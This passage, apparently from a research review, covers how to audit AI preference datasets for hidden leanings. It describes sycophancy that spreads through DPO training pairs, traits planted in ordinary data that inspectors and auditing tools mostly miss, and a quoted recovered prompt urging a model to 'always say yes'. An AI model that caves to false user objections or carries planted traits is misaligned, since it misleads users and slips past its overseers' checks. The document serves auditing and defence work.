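Findeis and colleagues also looked for biases in about 13,000 human preferences. When one answer put neutrality ahead of information, PRISM's participants preferred it 58% of the time. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, preferred it 41% of the time. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore combines opposite preferences about whether neutrality should come before information.

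Several constitutions can fit the same labels equally well, and a rule that fits may not be one the judges used. By default, the algorithm also drops any rule that applies to less than 10% of the pairs. In a general dataset, it would drop a rule about rent caps even if the judges' preference was strong, so an auditor interested in politics should run the method on the political pairs alone.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) relies less on a language model's guesses. The researchers convert the two answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data into a few recurring components, learns 32 features that describe these differences. About four are active in any pair. A language model names each feature after seeing five examples, and the researchers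 discard names that don't predict the feature in new pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

The first steps don't use the labels, so they show which preferences a dataset can measure. In PRISM, the answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, they differed more in content, such as luxury against budget travel. If no feature separates secular from religious answers, collecting more labels won't reveal which people prefer.

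The regression then shows what the judges chose. PRISM's participants marked answers down by 14 percentage points for declining to give an opinion on a controversial subject, and by 8 points for asserting a definite one. They seem to have wanted answers that engaged with the subject but stayed balanced, which a single rule about neutrality would not capture. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, the judges' strongest preference was against refusals, at −31 points, and they often chose toxic content instead.

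An auditor still has to read examples to interpret a measured preference. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that sustainability had usually been irrelevant to what the person had asked, so the result may not reflect hostility to environmentalism. A model trained on these labels could still learn to avoid the subject where it is relevant.

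This method found over 1.5 times as many significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*, including the dangerous ones on LMArena, which the older method missed. Its features captured only about two-thirds of what a trained reward model could predict. With 32 features per dataset, a rare political subject is also unlikely to get its own feature.

### Probing a reward model

An auditor can train a reward model on the whole dataset and compare its scores for opposed political statements, as Fulay and colleagues did. This avoids having to describe the differences between chosen and rejected responses in words. People should write the statements, and both sides should be equally well written. The auditor also needs a control, because Christian and colleagues found that a reward model keeps some leanings of the language model it starts from. To measure how much of the leaning was already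 there, the auditor can train a second reward model from the same base on the same pairs with shuffled labels.

The scores describe what the reward model learned, which may differ from what the judges meant. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* examines the same gap in fine-tuned models by estimating a feedback signal from a model's internal activity and comparing it with the feedback people gave.

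### Training a small model

The most direct check is to train a model on the data and see what changes. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at two stages of its training pipeline. They gave it 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object in 11 different ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

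About half of the DPO data came from delta learning, in which Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A model trained on these 125,000 pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The text was identical in both runs, so the difference must come from which answers were labelled as chosen.

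Swapping labels is a good control for an auditor too, because it doubles the contrast and holds everything else fixed. Several runs with different random seeds are necessary because chance alone can make two models differ by several points, as it did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

A trial that trains on too few pairs can also miss the effect. Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 randomly chosen delta-learning pairs to reproduce the full effect. An auditor who trained on only a few thousand could have cleared a dataset that more than doubled the model's sycophancy.

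### Why reading misses weak signals

A careful reader of the Olmo pairs would have concluded that the labels discouraged sycophancy. Only 4% of the conversations have more than one exchange, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact. In those, both answers complied and the chosen one was better. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored all the pairs for agreement with the user and flagged 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time.

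A simplified calculation shows how a model can learn a trait from a dataset even if an auditor can't detect it in a sample. Suppose the trait shifts some feature of the chosen answers by 0.02 standard deviations relative to the rejected ones. In 2,000 sampled pairs, the shifts add up to 40, but random variation is about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 45$, so the trait can't be distinguished from chance. In all 125,000 pairs, the shifts add up to 2,500, while random variation is about 354. DPO uses every pair and can exploit any consistent difference the model represents. An auditor would need the whole dataset and would have to know which feature to measure. Sonnet 5 had the whole dataset, but agreement was evidently the wrong feature.

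### Can a model find a planted trait?

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked models to inspect data from their experiments, in which teacher models had planted a liking for a subject in ordinary answers. One inspector was told only that something might be wrong, and began by looking for suspicious themes in 1,000 answers. Another received a full description of the method and the subject. The table shows the share of planted answers each one flagged.

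| Planted subject | Inspector without details | Fully informed inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Joseph Stalin | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% | 5.8% |

The first inspector flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, a higher share than in any dataset with planted examples, so its warnings were not useful. The method can still work on cruder datasets. Similar inspectors caught every planted example in some of these, including one that relied on an odd trigger word.

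The low rates partly reflect the design. Draganov and colleagues had already filtered the answers with GPT-5.1-mini, and both inspectors used that same model. A different or stronger inspector might do better, as a stricter judge did when Feng and colleagues filtered similar data. But even a classifier trained on real planted examples identified the right source only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. Removing the examples it flagged eliminated the liking for Stalin in GPT-4.1 mini but left the other three likings in place. These were also supervised examples, and nobody has run the same inspection on preference pairs.

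Questioning the trained model directly worked better than inspecting its data. When the researchers asked simple questions, such as what its favourite thing was, a judge model flagged a problem in every evaluation of the standard models with a planted trait, and in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing tool that questions a model at length, barely distinguished the two kinds of model. Direct questions were much less effective when the trait appeared only in response to certain phrases.

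### Searching for a prompt with the same effect

Direct questions help only if someone guesses what to ask. SALVE, which Hu and colleagues developed to recover hidden instructions, searches for a system prompt that would make a model behave as if it had been trained on the dataset. If the best prompt is about flattering users, training on the data will probably produce flattery.

SALVE starts its search with a soft prompt, a set of adjustable numbers that replaces the words of the system prompt. It adjusts these numbers to minimize the DPO loss on the dataset while keeping the model's weights fixed. It then prompts the same model to write out its system prompt in ordinary language. Because the reply is often generic, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time, trying up to 64 continuations at each step and keeping the four versions that fit the data best.

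The researchers first tested SALVE on lists of numbers from teacher models with a preference for one animal. Of 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the right animal. Seven common prompt-optimisation methods never named it, but an earlier method that also has the model put a soft prompt into words did so 17 times. SALVE often succeeded even on lists that had hardly changed the student models trained on them. A lack of change in a student is therefore weak evidence that its data are clean, because the trait might appear in another student or under another training method.

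To test SALVE on preference data, Hu and colleagues used pairs from Tulu 2.5 that logit-linear selection had picked to teach sycophancy or misalignment, with 25,000 pairs for each trait. They ran SALVE three times with each of five models. An auditor model then made ten attempts to identify the trait from each recovered prompt, with five guesses per attempt about what the data would teach. The prompt's score is the share of attempts in which at least one guess matched the trait.

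For sycophancy, 9 of the 15 prompts scored 0.8 or higher and 5 scored 0.1 or lower. One of the successful prompts included the words "100% never say no. 100% always say yes." All three runs with Olmo 3 scored 1.0, but only one of three runs with Qwen2.5 succeeded on the same data. For misalignment, at least one run succeeded with nearly every model. A single run can easily miss the trait, so an auditor should do several, preferably with more than one model.

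The control used 25,000 pairs drawn at random from the same pool. SALVE mostly returned generic assistant prompts, and 28 of the 30 scores (15 prompts, each checked for both traits) were zero. The highest score, 0.4 for sycophancy, apparently came from a run that returned an empty prompt. Sycophancy is a natural guess about any assistant, so an auditor needs this kind of control before treating a moderate score as a finding.

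SALVE has not yet been tested on the cases that matter most here, since its preference datasets all had a strong trait that someone had selected for, and none of the traits was political. A single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect, so it could describe a general lesson about formatting and miss a slight leaning on rent caps. Recovered prompts also contain invented details, such as a remark about being judgmental about carbs in a sycophantic prompt. The Olmo 3 pairs would be a good next test, since their effect is known and arose by accident.

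### Remedies and their costs

If the worked audit did reveal a bias, the simplest remedy would be to rebalance the labels. Reversing 24 of side A's 174 wins would leave each side with 150 and change 1.2% of the sampled pairs. But if side A had won because its responses were better written, those reversals would teach the model to prefer worse writing. Writing new pairs in which both responses are equally good avoids this but takes more work. Neither remedy will correct a model that already favors one side, because DPO on balanced pairs preserves that preference.

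Relabelling can work well when the unwanted preference is visible in particular pairs. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels where people had chosen unsafe content over a refusal. This raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its other abilities stayed about the same. Guessing would give 25%. But the researchers had to decide that refusing was right, so relabelling replaces the voters' values with the developer's. Few people would object to this when the request is for help with violence, but many would if the topic were immigration.

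Removing pairs fails when the signal is spread throughout the dataset. Blank and colleagues used a method that compares each pair with the change DPO made to the model's internal activity and drops the pairs that resemble it most. In earlier work, dropping 30,000 pairs this way reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%, but dropping 60,000 of the Olmo pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

Using several judges helps only if their leanings differ. Suppose three judges vote independently, and each picks side A 60% of the time. The majority will pick side A in

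$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

or 65% of pairs, so voting makes the shared leaning stronger. If one judge picks side A 60% of the time, another 40% and the third 50%, the majority splits evenly. Judges from three companies may still share a leaning, and a developer should measure each one's preferences on contested pairs before combining them. Extra judges also multiply the cost of labelling.

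The evidence is better for varying the models that write the answers. The other half of Olmo 3's DPO data came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and training on it alone produced less than half the increase in sycophancy. The original Tulu 3 data, also from a pool, slightly lowered sycophancy in the Tulu 3 model. Replacing those answers with ones from the two Qwen models more than doubled the sycophancy rate.

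Blank and colleagues also suggest using models with similar rates of the trait to write the chosen and rejected answers. For sycophancy, $\ln(s_c/s_r)$ accounted for about three-quarters of the variation among their trained students, where $s_c$ is the sycophancy rate of the model that writes the chosen answers and $s_r$ is the rate of the model that writes the rejected ones. This value is 3.1 for the two Qwen models and zero for models with equal rates. But delta learning depends on a gap in ability, and more capable models are often more sycophantic, so closing the sycophancy gap may mean accepting a smaller ability gap. The developer also has to know which trait to match.

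Changing the base model does not reliably protect against the weak hints in ordinary text, though it makes sense against number patterns that affect only closely related models. After training on answers from a Gemma 3 teacher that favoured Reagan, Qwen3 14B named Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers, Llama 3.1 8B in 74%, and Gemma 4 12B, the closest relative, in 6%. For Catholicism, the figures were 12%, 40% and 38% respectively. None of the three models gave these answers after training on clean data. A new base model also has its own leanings, which may create a different problem.

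Paraphrasing should remove traces that depend on exact wording. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every answer before training GPT-4.1 mini on them. With paraphrasing, the trained model named Reagan in 24% of answers instead of 78%, and Catholicism in 32% instead of 66%. The rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%, perhaps by chance, since each figure is based on about 50 questions. The reductions were mostly smaller in GPT-4.1.

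Paraphrasing preference data can also make the labels wrong, because the judge compared the original answers and a rewrite may improve the worse one. The paraphraser may leave traces of its own too, as the dolphin-loving model did in the experiments by Gisler and colleagues. If one neutral model rewrites both answers in every pair, those traces should largely cancel under DPO, though none of these studies has tested this.

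## What should a dataset's record of origin say?

A record of origin should identify the models or people that wrote and judged the answers, and describe the instructions they followed and how developers chose which pairs to keep. Readers can't work out most of this from the dataset's text, and the same file can change one model trained on it and not another, depending on which model wrote the file.

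A record also makes other checks easier. If it shows that one model wrote every chosen answer and another wrote every rejected one, an auditor can test those two models before training anything. If it names the judge, the auditor can give that judge the same pairs with the sides swapped.

### What the record has to cover

The record should give the exact version of any model used to produce the data, since OpenAI offered several versions under the name "GPT-4" in 2023 alone. It should also name the base model, because traits pass most readily between models with a shared starting point.

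A dataset's record should include the system prompts, which can determine the values an answer expresses, and the rule for labelling one answer as better. Bhatia and colleagues made their opposed pairs using a system prompt with a blank for the value. Without the prompts and the rule, the entry "Qwen2.5-72B wrote both answers" would be equally accurate for the data that taught support and the data that taught opposition.

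Some models shape a pair without writing or ranking its answers. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a small Qwen model wrote both answers, a failed attempt and a correction. A preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the hints for the corrections. It also wrote new prompts that the failed attempts satisfied, so that the researchers could add reversed pairs, and then approved 282 of 316 such pairs. A form with spaces only for "writer" and "judge" would leave out the hints. The paper names both models and gives the number of rejected candidates, which is more information than is provided with many datasets.

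A record should have a separate entry for selection, because logit-linear selection can add a trait to a model without changing a word or a label in the data. The entry should include both the kept and the dropped pairs, since the evidence of selection is in the difference between them.

### An example

The record below describes an invented dataset, TownPairs, made with invented models. It has 60,000 pairs, which its developers selected from 90,000 candidates.

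| Field | Entry | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Parent datasets | OpenTown 2.0 supplied 20,000 candidates, with their original IDs, writers and judges; the other 70,000 are new, and the next seven rows describe them | An earlier judge's leaning returns unnoticed, or duplicates give it extra weight |
| Prompts | Residents' questions to 12 city councils in 2025, in English | Missing subjects or loaded wording |
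| Writers | Larch 32B and Wren 8B, June 2026 weights, one answer each; Larch wrote 71% of the chosen answers | Habits of the model that usually wins become signs of a better answer |
| Writers' base models | Larch 32B Base for Larch; Larch 8B Base for Wren | A student from the same family picks up traces that other students would not |
| System prompts | "You advise city residents" for both writers; full text attached | An instruction gives the answers a trait that they never mention |
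| Judge | Heron 4, a closed model, through its maker's own service, 4–9 July 2026 | One judge's leaning recurs in thousands of pairs |
| Criteria | Accuracy, clarity and usefulness, each from 1 to 5, then averaged; full prompt attached | The judge counts agreement with its own views as usefulness |
| Human check | 40 paid raters in three countries labelled 500 pairs and agreed with Heron on 66% | Nobody knows whether people would have chosen differently |
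| Filter | Dropped pairs whose labels conflicted with the scores of Finch, a reward model built on Larch 8B Base; all scores attached | Selection adds a trait although every remaining pair is genuine |
| Discarded pairs | 30,000, in a separate file | Nobody can see what the filter changed |
| Later edits | 240 labels reversed on safety grounds; no paraphrasing | An editor's values replace the judge's |

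Suppose that 1,000 of the candidate pairs compare an answer supporting rent caps with one opposing them, and that the supporting answer won 520 (52%). The filter kept 700 of these pairs, and the supporting answer won 406 of them (58%). Of the 300 pairs the filter dropped, the supporting answer won only 114 (38%). This 20-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The filter raised the expected share of answers for side A from 69% to 96%, according to the formula for the ideal model with β = 0.1 and a starting model that is evenly divided. Someone with only the final file would see the 58% and probably blame the judges. The record points to Finch instead, but it doesn't show why Finch marked down the answers against rent caps in those pairs, which may have been badly written.

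### What developers record now

This information usually goes in a dataset card, a page that the uploader fills in on a site such as Hugging Face. These cards are often missing or thin. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had a model card, the equivalent page for models.

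The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training data, found similar gaps in licences. Its first audit, in 2023, covered more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, and when the sites did list a licence, it was often the wrong one. The group presented a later audit, of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, in 2025. Fewer than a third of these datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content across all the datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use. People had repackaged the material without recording the restrictions. A judge's name can be lost in the same way, and no licence requires anyone to keep it.

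Machine-readable bills of materials, which began as lists of a program's components, could help because software can follow their links from a model back to its data. SPDX, a widely used format, has had sections for AI models and datasets since version 3.0, with fields for known biases and for the methods used to collect and process the data. A developer could record the judge or system prompt in these fields, but SPDX has no field specifically for either.

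Developers of open preference datasets generally do better than this at naming the main models they used. UltraFeedback's developers named all 17 writers and the judge, and *Tulu 3* names GPT-4o. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) names a Tulu 3 model as the writer of its synthetic pairs and Qwen3 32B as the judge. It also identifies the source of some of its human pairs, a reformatted copy of an older dataset.

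Datasets record less about individual pairs. Djuhera and colleagues found that only a few datasets include scores to justify each choice. Others give two answers and a label, so a reader can't tell a narrow win from a clear one. The researchers released their own labels for task, difficulty and quality, which help people select pairs but can't identify a judge who wasn't recorded.

### Why the gaps persist

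Merging datasets causes many of the gaps in records of origin. A developer who combines five datasets may keep only the columns that all five share, usually the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. If the developer then relabels the pairs with a new judge, the old labels disappear too, although the first judge may have influenced which answers were available to compare.

Providers' terms also discourage companies from naming the model that generated their data. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. A company that names a closed teacher model may therefore be publishing evidence that it broke a contract, and writing only "synthetic data" is less risky. Some developers still name the model, as Tulu 3's did with GPT-4o, but the effect is likely to be strongest among the providers' commercial rivals, whose data outsiders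 already know least about.

Even an honest developer may be unable to describe a closed teacher fully. Its provider can change the model or its hidden instructions without changing the name, and can withdraw a preview version. The host matters too, as the copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service showed. The dates and the name of the service are therefore worth recording. A developer could also ask the teacher a fixed set of contested questions when generating the data and save its answers, so that auditors could examine them once the model is gone.

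### Can an outsider identify the teacher?

A student model may show signs of its teacher even if the developer won't name it. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small and old model, on the outputs of five possible teachers. Comparing the wording of student and teacher identified the teacher little better than guessing, but using grammar worked better. The researchers counted common sequences of four parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun, verb, and trained a simple classifier on them. It picked the right teacher 51–71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

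Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, did much better by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They have each candidate teacher answer a set of questions and measure how well the student predicts those answers, as an average loss per token. They then subtract this from the earlier version's loss on the same answers:

$$f = \ell_{\text{earlier}} - \ell_{\text{student}}$$

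The teacher with the highest score is the likeliest source. In an invented case with two candidates:

| | Loss of earlier version | Loss of student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A's answers | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Teacher B's answers | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

A is more likely than B to be the student's teacher, because training improved the student's predictions of A's answers far more. The student predicts B's answers better, but only because they are easier for any model to predict.

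This method identified the teacher of all 19 students in the controlled tests, each time from four candidates. In one test, 32 training examples were enough. It also picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven released models known to have learned from R1.

These results depend on favourable conditions. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method never identified R1. Many closed models also hide their reasoning. An unusual prompt format during training reduced the method's successes to two students out of four, or three with a modified method.

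Deciding whether any candidate taught a model is harder than picking the teacher from a list known to include it. Rawat and colleagues decided correctly 82.9% of the time for students they hadn't used to set the threshold, but only 60.5% of the time for new teachers, where guessing would give 50%. With a new teacher, the test also gave a false positive in 5 of 19 cases.

The method assumes that the student imitated a single teacher's answers in its last stage of training, and it requires access to the probabilities that the models assign to text. An ordinary preference dataset breaks the single-teacher assumption because several models may have written the answers. A judge is even harder to identify because it may contribute no text. Identifying the teacher can sometimes expose a false statement about supervised fine-tuning, but it can't yet replace a record of who wrote and judged the preference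 pairs.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every training stage, from pretraining to alignment and fine-tuning. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

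In the section on synthetic data, a provider names any general-purpose models on the market that generated such data and describes any other models that did, including its own unreleased ones. The section expressly covers alignment through AI feedback, so a provider that had a model judge its new pairs should arguably name the judge. But the section excludes models that only "clean or enrich data", and a model that filters pairs probably falls under that exception.

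Public datasets go in a different section, even if a model wrote them. In that section, a provider has to name a text dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public text used in training. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. UltraFeedback has 340,025 pairs, or about 340 million tokens at a generous 1,000 tokens per pair, so the threshold would be almost 900 times the size of the dataset. A provider can therefore train on GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback without naming either the dataset or GPT-4.

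The template requires only a narrative description of labels that a provider commissions from people. It doesn't require criteria, system prompts, discarded data or the exact mixture, and providers don't have to publish preference pairs or describe them separately.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data. It says OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models" but doesn't name them. On human data, it says that OpenAI and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks. The filing doesn't mention preference pairs or judges, so a reader can't tell whether the three named models wrote answers, judged them or did both.

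Compliance is uneven. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the group reported that wording on synthetic data was often unclear, although the template has explicit fields for it. Its later count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to lack a required one. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4 received a D+ for both. Some small developers did much better, including the Swiss team behind Apertus, which received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness.

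The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests might give regulators more detail than the public summaries contain.

### What American rules require

US federal rules concern what a model does more than where its data came from. President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in July 2025, and White House budget director Vought gave agencies instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo applies to language models that agencies buy. Agencies had to update their procedures by 11 March 2026 and review existing contracts (GovExec, 2025). In May, the Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers a letter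 about the memo.

The OMB memo sets out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), models must be neutral and nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the models' outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

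The word "intentionally" does not cover much of what the experiments found, such as the political shift from training on workplace policies. A record of origin would matter most in a dispute about intent, since instructions to annotators or a judge model's system prompt could show what a developer intended. Yet the executive order lets vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. Vendors must also measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Those measurements could reveal a political leaning but not its source. The neutrality principle does not itself require vendors to disclose preference data.

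A separate California law on training data requires a high-level summary. The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic did not reveal details of specific datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists datasets made with "synthetic distilled data" among its sources but doesn't name the model the company distilled.

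### Trade secrets, cost and false assurance

Developers can reasonably object that a full record would reveal their methods. A good filter or judging prompt may take months to develop, and competitors could copy it quickly. The European Commission accepts part of this argument. Its *General FAQ* explains that the level of detail the template requires varies by source to protect trade secrets.

A similar division would work for preference data. The public could see the names and versions of the models, the number of pairs and the parent datasets, while auditors and large customers could see the prompts, scores and discarded pairs in confidence. The developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full record, a short code that changes if the file does, so that nobody could secretly rewrite it. These measures wouldn't persuade a developer to reveal that it used a teacher model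 whose provider forbids training on its outputs. Providers could reduce that problem by allowing customers to use outputs in research datasets that name the source model.

A full record is easier to keep for a new dataset than to reconstruct for an old one. A pipeline already has the prompts, scores and model names in memory when it makes a pair, and only has to save them. At 5 kilobytes each, the 30,000 discarded pairs in the example would take up 150 megabytes. Reconstructing the history of a dataset from 2022 can be impossible, and demanding a complete record would drive useful old data out of circulation. Missing details should be entered as "unknown", so that an auditor at least knows where to test. Details about raters need more care than details about models, because raters' politics are private. Totals for each group are enough for most audits.

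False assurance is the most serious of the three problems. A tidy form could make an unchecked dataset look safe. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the European summaries have no central registry and no outside audit, so readers have to trust the providers' own answers. Even a truthful record doesn't show what a model will learn. Olmo 3's developers published their data, and the preference pairs still made the model more sycophantic.

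But this openness let other researchers trace the effect to the delta-learning pairs. A record is a useful guide to testing, but people should not treat it as a certificate. If the record names an open judge and gives the exact prompt and settings, auditors can also test the record itself by rerunning the judge on a few hundred pairs and checking whether it reproduces the labels. Nobody can do this with a closed judge after its provider has withdrawn it.
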